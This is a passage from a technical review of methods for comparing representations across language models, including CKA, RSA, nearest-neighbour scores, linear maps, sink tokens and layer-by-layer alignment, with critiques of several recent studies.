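A random rotation does worse than predicting zero because it adds the variance of its wrong predictions to the error, but the whole range of results spans only one percentage point. Rank-limited regression with k = 1 explains 99.5 per cent of the variance, and each further direction adds about 0.0005 percentage points. A plot of variance explained against k would therefore make it look as if the two models share a single dimension, even if they agree on all 1,024.

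When the dominant direction comes from sink tokens, the score depends on very few rows, which in Wang's data for layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B would be fewer than one in a hundred. The sink's vector is nearly the same in every text, so a map could score about 99.5 per cent even if the researcher had paired each text with the wrong one, as long as first tokens stayed matched with first tokens. Running that mismatched fit is an easy way to find out how much of a score comes from the sink. Another check is to compute the variance explained separately for each direction and take the unweighted average. A map that captures only the top direction then scores 0.1 per cent.

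Variance explained and usefulness can also diverge for maps within a single model. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave a model the same texts or images after two instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or its emotion. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the last input token's hidden state under the first instruction to its hidden state under the second: a constant shift, a rotation with one scale factor, a rotation with a separate scale for each axis, an affine map fitted by ridge regression, and a small neural network. They then inserted the mapped vector into the model on new inputs and checked whether the output suited the second instruction.

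In three language models and three vision-language models, the shift and the rotation explained much of the variance and made the outputs more like those for the second instruction. But the affine map was the first to come close to restoring how the second instruction grouped the inputs, and behaviour improved with it. The part of the change that a rotation misses can account for little variance and still matter for the task. Cheng and Kriegeskorte count the shift between the two averages as explained variance, which makes the simplest maps look better than they would on centred data.

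### Ridge regression shrinks the weak directions

Along each principal direction of X, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares prediction by

variance / (variance + γ)

with γ in the same units as the variance. The penalty barely affects directions with variance far above γ, and nearly erases those far below it. In the width-1,024 example the top direction has a variance of 0.995 and each of the others has 0.0000049.

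| Penalty γ | Top direction keeps | Each weak direction keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the top variance | 99% | 0.05% |
| 1% of the average variance | 99.999% | 33% |
| One twenty-millionth of the top variance | nearly 100% | 99% |

A penalty of 1 per cent of the top variance almost completely removes 1,023 of the 1,024 directions. If the two models matched perfectly, the fit would still explain 99.5 per cent of the variance, so the loss would not be apparent from the score.

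Choosing γ by held-out error may not solve this problem. The weak directions together can improve the score by at most half a percentage point, and a slightly better prediction of the sink's length could outweigh that. Shrinking the weak directions makes sense if they contain only noise, but ridge regression shrinks them according to their variance in X, regardless of how well they predict Y.

### Whitening and truncation

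Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so every direction counts equally in the fit and a ridge penalty affects them all alike. It also removes differences in relative variance that a rotation cannot undo. When both models' activations are whitened, the singular values of C are the correlations between paired directions, all between 0 and 1. If the two models agree perfectly, the ratio of 204,000 in C becomes 1, and all planes are equally strong. *An Analysis of SVD for Deep Rotation Estimation* (2020) examines this ideal case and finds that, when noise is equally strong in every entry, UVᵀ estimates the true rotation more accurately on average than Gram–Schmidt, which makes the columns perpendicular one at a time.

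However, whitening stretches noise as much as signal. Suppose noise contributes one millionth of the total variance in each direction of the width-1,024 example. Before whitening, noise makes up 0.1 per cent of the total variance. But it makes up a fifth of the variance in each weak direction, and whitening enlarges those directions 451 times as much as the top one. After whitening, noise therefore makes up about 20 per cent of the total. Whitening also cannot recover an angle that noise has already obscured. In the example with singular values of 1, 0.001 and 0.001, it would divide both the noise and the signal in the weak plane by 0.001, leaving the angle as uncertain as before.

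In whitened coordinates, regression multiplies the prediction along each direction by its correlation ρ, which shrinks the uncertain directions most, while a rotation keeps every prediction at full length. Along each direction, regression explains ρ² of the variance and the rotation explains 2ρ − 1.

| Correlation | Regression explains | Whitened rotation explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 80% |
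| 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | −80% |

Regression always has lower squared error than a rotation on the data used to fit it, but its predictions vary less than real activations do. The rotation's output has a realistic spread, although most of that spread is wrong along poorly correlated directions. If the mapped vectors are going into another model, a realistic spread could matter more than squared error.

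Whitening also needs many more rows than coordinates. If n points span n − 1 directions, whitening places them all at equal distances from one another. Two unrelated sets of n such points will therefore match perfectly after a rotation once both are whitened. In the three-token table, for example, whitening turns a triangle with sides of 9.1, 9.1 and 2 into an equilateral one.

Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing is gentler, because it limits how far the weakest directions stretch. Truncation keeps only the top k directions of each model and drops both the noise and the signal in the rest. Choosing k is difficult, since the common rule of keeping 99 per cent of the variance would leave a single direction in the width-1,024 example. A better rule is to keep the directions that recur when computed separately on two halves of the texts. If sink tokens cause the dominant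 direction, dropping their rows removes it without amplifying anything, though coordinates that are large on every token would remain.

### StateBridge

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares whitened rotation with ridge regression. Four copies of one language model work on a problem in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and judge, and pass messages as vectors instead of text. The sender's last 64 final-layer vectors must be converted into vectors the receiver can use as input embeddings. StateBridge centres and whitens these vectors and the embeddings of the same 64 tokens, fits a rotation between the two sets, and reverses the embeddings' whitening on the rotated vectors. It then rescales every vector to the average length of an embedding, because the final-layer vectors are about 140 times as long, and moves each one 30 per cent of the way towards the nearest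 embedding in the vocabulary.

With Qwen3-4B, replacing the whitened rotation by ridge regression lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 82.4 to 74.9.

| Benchmark | Whitened rotation | Ridge | Ordinary text messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 70.3 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.8 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
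| MBPP+ (programming) | 75.9 | 61.5 | 69.8 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 79.7 |
| Average | 82.4 | 74.9 | 78.9 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the two programming benchmarks, where ridge also does worse than text. On the other three benchmarks, it trails the rotation by an average of 1.4 points. A prefix of random noise averaged 48.8, compared with 71.6 for a single model working alone, so the receiver's output depends on what the vectors contain.

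Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to ridge regression distorting the distances between the sender's vectors, which a rotation preserves. They also prove that ridge regression always outputs a combination of the 64 token embeddings, and that its output converges to those embeddings as the penalty goes to zero, so in that limit the receiver gets nothing beyond the text.

The whitened rotation has the same limit. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 coordinates, but 64 different tokens span at most 63 directions after centring. Complete whitening puts the 64 vectors at equal distances from one another and does the same to their embeddings. A rotation can then match the two sets perfectly, and undoing the whitening returns the original token embeddings. StateBridge adds a constant of 0.001 to the variances, which makes the whitening incomplete. But the final-layer vectors are 140 times as long as the embeddings,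 so their variances are roughly 20,000 times as large, and the constant probably makes little difference to them. Repeated tokens leave some singular values at zero, and the rotation is arbitrary in the corresponding directions.

It is therefore doubtful that the rotation scored higher because it preserved the sender's geometry. Peng and colleagues also describe a case in which the critic, given only 16 vectors, used the medical term "koilonychia" although the last 16 tokens did not contain it. But the critic's standard prompt includes the question, which mentioned flat nails. The ablation has no run that inserts the 64 token embeddings unchanged, which would show whether the mapped vectors carry anything more than the embeddings do. It also lacks a rotation without whitening and a ridge regression with it, so the scores cannot separate the effect of whitening from that of the rotation. The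 experiment does not test whether a map between two different models would work on new text, because the sender and receiver are copies of one model and each map is fitted to the same vectors it transmits.

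## What low rank does to similarity scores

Similarity scores compare two models without fitting a map between them, but a dominant direction can distort them as badly as it distorts variance explained. The scores weight directions and inputs differently, so some are far more susceptible to this distortion than others.

### Four scores and what they ignore

Linear CKA starts from one table per model, which holds the dot product of every pair of inputs. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices, the tables are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the size of both tables:

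CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

*MIPIC* (2026) gives the general form of CKA, in which other measures of similarity between two inputs can replace the dot product. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) points out that rotating a model's space, reordering its coordinates or multiplying all its activations by one constant leaves the score unchanged. With centring, adding a constant offset also leaves the score unchanged, but stretching individual directions changes it. A Procrustes fit depends on the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance XᵀY, while CKA depends on the sum of their squares, so CKA puts even more weight on the strongest directions.

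With few inputs and many coordinates, CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices. Every input has a positive dot product with itself, so the diagonals of the two models' dot-product tables are similar whatever the models represent. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem. Debiased CKA removes the contribution of these self-comparisons. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is unchanged by the same transformations as CKA.

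Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only the order of the distances between inputs in each model. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measures the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the Pearson correlation between their vectors' coordinates. The score is the Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of the two models' lists of distances. It therefore doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, and any change that keeps the distances in the same order leaves it the same. RSA is exactly invariant to rotations with cosine distance but not with Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, because a rotation can change that average.

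Mutual nearest neighbours, the score Huh and colleagues used, is the average overlap between two models' lists of each input's k nearest neighbours. Two models could arrange their clusters in completely different ways and still score 1, provided that every input kept the same k neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) scales all vectors to length 1 before finding neighbours, so its lists depend on angles alone. Scores based on angles can change when the same offset is added to every vector, so centring the data can affect both RSA and mutual nearest neighbours.

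### CKA with one dominant direction

Let q_i be the share of variance along direction i in the first model and r_j the share along direction j in the second. Let ρ_ij be the correlation, across inputs, between positions along those two directions. CKA then becomes

CKA = Σ q_i r_j ρ_ij² / √(Σ q_i² × Σ r_j²)

where the sum in the numerator covers every pair of directions. In the width-1,024 example, where the top direction has 99.5 per cent of the variance in both models, the top pair has a weight of 0.995², or 0.99. The 1,023 weak pairs add only about 0.00000002 in total, even if they match perfectly. CKA therefore equals the squared correlation between the two top directions to within 0.00001, whatever the other directions do.

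The top direction can control the score with far less than 99.5 per cent of the variance. CKA squares each direction's share of the variance, so a direction with 10 per cent of the variance has 93 per cent of the weight if the other 1,023 directions share the rest equally.

When sink tokens cause the dominant direction, a token's coordinate along it shows little more than whether the token is a sink. If both models have their sinks on the same tokens, CKA over a pooled matrix is close to 1, even if the models represent every ordinary token differently. In texts of 128 tokens, CKA drops to about 0.50 if one model has a sink only on the first token and the other has sinks of equal norm on the first token and the first period. If each model has one sink per text but on different tokens, CKA is about 0.00006, even if all the ordinary tokens match.

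A dominant direction can also affect every input. Suppose it divides 1,024 inputs into two equal, distant groups, and the other directions determine the distances within each group. The table shows what each score would be, with k = 10, if the models agreed only on the groups or only on everything else.

| Score | Only the groups agree | Only the rest agrees |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
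| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.44 |

RSA is less distorted because ranks do not measure how far apart the groups are. Mutual nearest neighbours mostly reflects the weak directions, since nearly all of an input's closest neighbours are in its own group and the weak directions determine which ones they are. Sinks in a pooled matrix also barely affect this score. With one sink in 128 rows, the sinks' own neighbour lists make up less than 1 per cent of the average, and sinks seldom appear in the lists of ordinary tokens.

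Experiments confirm that CKA can depend on very little of the data. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari et al. (2023) showed that a model's CKA can easily be changed without substantially changing what the model does. They also showed that CKA is sensitive to moving a subset of the inputs together, which is similar to what a model does to its sink tokens.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) describes a related test that compares a set of points with a copy in which 98 per cent of them are unchanged. One version uses 1,000 random points in a 50-dimensional unit cube. Moving 20 of them 10 units in the same direction would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.3, and moving them 100 units would lower it to about 0.01. For scores based only on the order of distances, the paper derives limits on the change that depend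 on the proportion of outliers but not on how far they move.

### Corrections for a dominant direction

Researchers correct for dominant directions in several ways, each of which leaves something behind.

| Correction | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the first token | The sink on that token | Later sinks, oversized coordinates |
| Centring | Whatever all rows share | Sinks in a pooled matrix |
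| Scaling each row to length 1 | Differences in length between tokens | Coordinates that are large on every token |
| Clipping | The most extreme values | Large values below the cutoff |
| Z-scoring each coordinate | Differences in variance between coordinates | Dominant directions made up of many correlated coordinates |
| Removing top components | The strongest directions, with any signal in them | The rest of the spectrum |

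Scaling rows to length 1 has a large effect when a few long token vectors cause the low rank, as in Wang's middle layer, where it raised the effective rank from 1.06 to 309. Koepke and colleagues clip extreme values, as Huh and colleagues did. Clipping and z-scoring (dividing each centred coordinate by its standard deviation) both act on each coordinate separately, so the final score is no longer invariant to rotations applied before either step.

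The order of centring and scaling also matters. In the earlier example of 128-token texts with a sink of length 100, the average row has a component of 0.78 along the sink direction, so centring shifts every ordinary vector by 0.78 in the opposite direction. If the researcher then scales the rows to length 1, 38 per cent of each ordinary row's squared length lies along the sink direction, which makes ordinary tokens look more alike than they are. Scaling first reduces the shift to 0.008, and dropping the sink first avoids it.

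Z-scoring has the same problem if the standard deviations are calculated with the sinks included. If the sink's length were all in one coordinate, that coordinate's standard deviation would be 8.8, about 280 times that of an ordinary coordinate. Dividing by it would almost remove that coordinate from the ordinary tokens.

Removing top components is the riskiest correction, because the strongest directions may be the ones the models share. Koepke and colleagues compared image and language models on ImageNet photographs and long captions, keeping only the strongest few directions of each model. RSA was highest, at 0.75, with three directions, which carried 80 per cent of the weight in CKA, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Removing the top three would therefore have discarded the part where the models were most similar. The weaker directions were not just noise, since adding them kept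 bringing each model closer to its own full representation.

Centring has the best direct evidence. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared 30 sets of representations from language, text-embedding, image and combined image–text models. For language models, they averaged the middle layer's residual stream over the tokens of each caption and scaled the result to length 1. They then subtracted the mean over the dataset and scaled again. On samples of 1,000 captioned pictures, this raised the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours for every pair of models. They found the same trend on two other datasets and with other scores, including CKA.

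The gain in neighbour overlap cannot come from a higher chance level, because that level depends only on k and the number of inputs. CKA already centres the data, so its gain must come from the second scaling. Bangachev and colleagues regard the mean as a bias specific to each model, and caution that subtracting it may remove only the dominant part of that bias. In language models, some of the bias may be the sink, which is part of every averaged row. Repeating the experiment without first tokens would show how much of the bias is due to the sink.

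### Shuffled pairs

The shuffled baseline that Gröger and colleagues use to correct for searching over layers also shows what a single pair of unrelated layers would score. They shuffle one model's rows 200 times, sort the 200 scores together with the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as a threshold. If the models were unrelated, the real score would exceed it at most 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale:

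calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.80, but stays at 0.85 if the threshold is 0.01. For the best score among many layer pairs, the threshold has to come from the maxima of the shuffled scores, because calibrating each pair separately still leaves the maximum inflated. You et al. use the same procedure for all their measures.

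For CKA, the average score over all possible shuffles has a simple formula:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_X × PR_Y) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of inputs, and PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios of the two activation matrices. If the data vary equally along 4,096 independent directions but there are only 1,024 inputs, each matrix has a participation ratio of about 819, and unrelated models score about 0.80, which is why wide models can appear similar. Gröger and colleagues find that the chance level grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs, and that their calibration closely matches the formulas for debiased CKA.

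In a nearly rank-one layer, the chance level of CKA is tiny, and comparing against shuffled data can mislead. With 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and a sink of length 100 on each first token, the participation ratio is about 1.03 and the average shuffled CKA is about 0.000008. An unshuffled CKA near 1 then looks highly significant, although it may show only that both models put their sinks on the first token. Debiasing does not help, because the sinks really are at the same positions in both models.

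A better baseline is the mismatched pairing already suggested for linear maps, which shuffles whole texts but keeps first tokens matched with first tokens. Gröger and colleagues say grouped inputs need restricted shuffles of this kind. The shuffled CKA is then also near 1, which shows that a high score doesn't require matching texts. But the resulting threshold is so close to 1 that dropping the sinks is the only practical way to compare the ordinary tokens.

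### Random directions with matching covariance

Another baseline is used for testing whether directions are related. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, asked whether the direction that separates refusals from compliance lies within a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. The test compares how much of that direction falls inside the subspace with how much of random directions does, where the random directions are drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. Matching the covariance is meant to be stricter than choosing directions uniformly, since real directions tend to lie where the activations vary most.

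This baseline is much less useful when one direction has nearly all the variance. Almost every random draw then points close to that direction or its opposite, so the draws align closely with one another and with any subspace that includes part of that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the random projections was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, so a real direction could score only slightly higher. In Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.36, but the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between pairs of random directions was high in both models, at 0.90 in Llama and 0.995 in Qwen.

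| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low participation ratios to one coordinate that carries nearly all the variance, but the shares in the table are too small for that. A participation ratio of 1.5 requires a direction with at least 67 per cent of the variance, more than twice the share of Llama's largest coordinate. Either the dominant direction combines several coordinates, as massive activations often do, or the ratios and shares come from different sets of tokens.

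The recommended fix is to z-score each coordinate, excluding sink tokens, and recompute both the directions and the baseline. Another fix is to remove every coordinate that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance. In one case, the two fixes gave opposite results. After z-scoring, the refusal direction's projection onto the moral subspace was 0.20, above the control directions' 0.10. Removing the large coordinates instead gave 0.21, below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the baseline can fix a space that is really rank one, and that researchers should measure at a different token position or use a different prompt format.

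The evidence comes from one research programme and a few models, but the arithmetic applies to any layer with a participation ratio near 1. In such a layer, even real relationships look ordinary when compared with matched random directions, while trivial agreement about sinks can look meaningful when compared with shuffled pairs.

### Convergence after calibration

Calibration weakened the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in scores that compare all inputs at once, but not in neighbour scores. Gröger and colleagues measured this change by calculating how closely language models' agreement with vision models followed the language models' capability, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures.

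| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but much of the apparent convergence in CKA came from wider and deeper models having higher chance levels. Bangachev and colleagues object that the theory behind the width effect assumes random, independent entries, whereas real representations are highly structured. They suggest that wider models have more room to keep their features nearly perpendicular, which would make their representations genuinely more similar. The objection applies more to the theory than to the calibration, which shuffles real activations. Neither argument covers dominant directions, so calibrated CKA may still describe only the few strongest directions in each model.

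The neighbour result has a different weakness, because its meaning depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and some may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 inputs | Among 15 million |
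|---|---|---|
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, so that it always held 1 per cent of the inputs. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer order within them. With a million inputs, stronger language models matched the vision model's ten nearest neighbours little better than weaker ones did, but they did match its nearest 1 per cent better. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is coarse.

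Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall is not just a property of the score. One such pair, OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, belongs to a single family. Even across families, six language models had almost the same ranking of distances between long captions of the same type of object, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98.

Wu and Khosla found much weaker agreement among 16 language models, including BERT-style encoders, GPT-2 and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They compared the models' penultimate layers on single sentences. RSA averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of web sentences, but about 0.10 when they counted only the pairs among each sentence's closest 0.5 per cent. Some of this drop would occur even if the models disagreed equally at every scale, because a correlation falls when the distances compared cover a narrower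 range. Koepke and colleagues used different models, texts and layers, so their figures are also hard to compare with these.

### Scrambled text

The choice of score also affects conclusions about what models share. Wu and Khosla compared models on 750 sentences, first giving both models the original sentences, then giving one of them altered versions.

| Second model's text | RSA |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.47 |
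| Paraphrase | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |

By this measure, scrambling the words removes more than half of the agreement. Wu and Khosla repeated the comparison with Procrustes and unrestricted linear maps, scoring each by the correlation between the mapped vectors and the other model's real vectors. The conditions ranked in the same order, but scrambled text and word lists lowered agreement less than they did under RSA.

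A dominant direction could produce this difference. The correlation between mapped and real vectors depends most on directions with high variance, so it would stay high if those directions reflected which words are present regardless of their order. RSA uses angles and ranks, which give directions with lower variance more influence. Wu and Khosla do not test this explanation. They centre the vectors and average only over ordinary tokens, which excludes a sink on a special beginning-of-sequence token. Qwen models add no such token, so their sink falls on the first word and remains in the average.

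Some results hold regardless of which score is used. Changing a sentence's logic, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", sharply reduced agreement on all three measures, with RSA falling from 0.43 to 0.18.

In another comparison, both models read the same invented words in random order. RSA was still 0.31, compared with about 0.48 for sentences with a single invented word. Shuffled pairs would give an RSA near zero, so they are too weak a baseline for claims about shared meaning. Nonsense text is a stricter baseline because it preserves any similarity that can come from spelling and tokenization alone.

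## How alignment changes with depth

Several groups have compared language models layer by layer. Some found that agreement between models stays level through the network, some that it rises towards the end, and others that it appears only in the last layer or two. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the groups measured agreement.

### Corresponding layers have similar neighbours

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts, took the last token's vector after each layer, and scored pairs of layers by mutual nearest neighbours, using ten neighbours and cosine distance. The score expected by chance is about 0.005.

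For one of the texts, a web page about ice climbing, the nearest neighbours change with depth in much the same way in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma have seven of the page's ten nearest neighbours in common, and many of the neighbours end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma have six of ten in common, but none of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 are among its neighbours at layer 10.

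Wolfram and Schein arranged the scores for each pair of models in a grid, with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. The highest scores lay near the diagonal, so a layer a third of the way through one model best matched a layer about a third of the way through the other. To test this pattern, they resampled the grid in blocks of five by five layers, which preserves the similarity between adjacent layers but destroys the diagonal. The diagonal was statistically significant for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

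Wolfram and Schein compared each layer with its best match in the other model and found that middle layers agreed about as well as early and late ones. They note that an earlier study of older models, including BERT, found more agreement in early layers.

The inputs also affect the profile. When one model was given passages from English books and the other was given German translations, agreement was lower and the diagonal was weak. Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models' representations agreed closely at every depth on web text, but much less in the late layers on prompts that test instruction following.

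### Text with text, and text with images

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used the same score to compare the language model Qwen3-8B with the image model DINOv3. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, averaged Qwen3-8B's vectors over the tokens of each caption, and compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Alignment appeared mainly in later layers. The score peaked at 0.143, between layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 21 in DINOv3.

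Two text models, Qwen3-8B and the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2, agreed much earlier and more strongly, scoring about 0.5 across many pairs of early and middle layers. No final layer gave the highest score in any of these comparisons, and some final layers scored far below it.

The two text models read the same captions, so their early layers can agree on wording, punctuation or length. An image model receives only pixels, so it can match a language model only on what the caption describes, which the language model has to work out from the words. Herbst and colleagues likewise attribute the late agreement to more abstract representations in later layers. However, the early agreement comes from one pair of text models, and the score does not show how much of it concerns meaning.

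### Agreement about what changes the output

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the directions along which a layer influences the model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that assigns each word a vector at each layer:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation. J is a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how a small change at the layer affects the final layer at the same and later tokens. To a first approximation, v is the direction in which a small change at that layer most increases the word's score. Murphy and Brostow call the geometry of these vectors the model's J-space.

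Researchers computed J-spaces for 1,456 English words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they centred the vectors and tabulated the cosine similarity of every pair of words. They then used debiased CKA to compare the models' tables at 16 evenly spaced depths. Averaged over 207 pairs of models from different families, the CKA score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to a plateau of 0.78 between 60 and 87 per cent of the way through the models. Shuffling the words gave a score of 0.002.

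Much of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrices, which score 0.64 on their own. Models with trained unembeddings but randomly reset layers scored 0.57. Murphy and Brostow therefore removed from each model's table the part that its unembedding could predict. Agreement in the remainder still rose with depth, from 0.40 to 0.54, so the trained layers also contribute some agreement.

The J-space profile also has to fall at the last layer. Nothing is left to differentiate through there, so J is the identity matrix, v equals u, and the score is 0.64 by definition.

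Murphy and Brostow also compared ordinary activations for the same words. They averaged the last token's vector over text snippets that ended in each word, and clipped values above the 95th percentile. Clipping made a large difference in the late layers.

| Compared in late layers | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| J-space, not clipped | 0.78 |
| Activations, not clipped | 0.76 |
| Activations, clipped | 0.88 |

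Alignment between models is about the same in J-space and in their activations when neither is clipped. Clipping the activations raises their alignment clearly above that in J-space, but Murphy and Brostow never clipped the J-space vectors, so the comparison is uneven. Oversized coordinates probably explain most of the increase. In late layers, 7 of 17 models had at least one activation coordinate whose variance was more than ten times the median and that largely determined one of the main directions. Only two Gemma-3 models had such a coordinate in J-space. Different models are unlikely to share an oversized coordinate, so clipping raises the CKA score by limiting its influence.

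### Middle layers read by an output head

In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), alignment changes with depth almost as a step function. Gorbett and Jana use ridge regression to fit an affine map from one model's vectors to another's. They then pass the mapped vectors directly to the second model's output head (its unembedding matrix), without running that model's transformer layers.

The depth experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each map was fitted on about 1.55 million matched tokens from 4,000 exam questions and tested on 100 other multiple-choice questions.

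| Depth of the mapped layers | Qwen to Llama's head | Llama to Qwen's head |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0% | 0% |
| About half | 0% | 0% |
| About three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last | 70% | 58% |

On their own, Qwen answered 70 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama 58 per cent, so the last-layer maps preserved the first model's accuracy. Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear alignment exists only in the final one or two layers.

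The zeros do not support that conclusion. At half depth, the map predicts the second model's middle-layer vectors, which then skip that model's remaining layers and go to its output head. Even a perfect map would only reproduce the second model's own middle-layer vectors, which the head was not trained to decode. Gorbett and Jana do not report the second model's score when its own middle-layer vectors go directly to its head. If that score is also 0, the experiment cannot measure alignment at that depth.

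A score of 0 is a sign of unreadable output, since random guessing on four-option questions would give about 25 per cent. The maps from middle layers produced fragments of rare tokens instead of answers. The results one layer before the last also suggest a problem with the head, because accuracy falls from 58 per cent to 0 when Llama is mapped to Qwen but only from 70 to 67 per cent in the other direction. Gorbett and Jana suggest that mapping into Llama's wider space is more forgiving. Alternatively, Qwen's last layer may change its vectors so much that Qwen's own head cannot decode the layer before it. Decoding each model's own second-to-last layer would test this.

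A fairer test would insert the mapped vector at the matching layer of the second model and then run the remaining layers. Murphy and Brostow did this by mapping steering vectors between the middle layers of models from different families, and the vectors still changed the output as intended. This would be unlikely if the middle layers had no linear correspondence.

Gorbett and Jana also report that the "ridge residual" reached machine epsilon, about 10⁻¹², at every depth, and take this to mean that the poor accuracy was not due to the solver. They do not define the residual. It is unlikely to be the difference between the mapped and actual vectors. Each output coordinate has only about 4,000 adjustable coefficients to fit 1.55 million tokens, so an error of zero would require one model's vectors to be an exact linear function of the other's. That would be perfect alignment at the very depths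 where they say alignment fails. For another pair of models, they report a training loss of about 1.5. The residual probably measures how precisely the software solved the regression equations,

(XᵀX + γI)M = XᵀY

which it can do to within rounding error even when the map fits badly.

### Why the last layer is easy to map

Two models that make similar predictions will have last layers related by a nearly linear map, whatever happens in their earlier layers. Let h be a final vector after normalisation and U the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary item. The scores for the next token are Uh. If models A and B share a vocabulary and assign nearly the same probabilities, their scores can differ only by a constant added to every item, which subtracting the average row from each U removes. With Ũ for the adjusted matrices,

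Ũ_A h_A ≈ Ũ_B h_B

A vocabulary has far more items than a vector has coordinates, so this can usually be solved for A's vector:

h_A ≈ (Ũ_AᵀŨ_A)⁻¹ Ũ_AᵀŨ_B h_B

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix multiplied by B's vector. The argument depends on a shared vocabulary, which fits Gorbett and Jana's results on free text generation. They had other language models rate the text from 1 to 10. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. The better pairs scored between 3.9 and 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models working alone.

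However, a shared tokenizer is not enough. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B have identical tokenizers, but mapping the smaller model to the larger one's head scored only 1.8. Mapping Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 and the reverse mapping scored 1.9, although the tokenizers overlap equally in both directions. Gorbett and Jana attribute the small models' failures to the limited capacity of the model that does the processing. This is also consistent with the derivation, since a weak model's predictions differ more from a strong model's.

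### Why the profiles differ

The groups differed in almost every choice that could affect a profile.

| Study | Vectors compared | Measure | Layers paired by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram and Schein | Last token of each web text | Shared neighbours | Best match |
| Herbst and colleagues | Average over each caption | Shared neighbours | All combinations |
| Murphy and Brostow | One vector per word | Debiased CKA | Relative depth |
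| Gorbett and Jana | Every token of exam questions | Accuracy through the output head | Relative depth |

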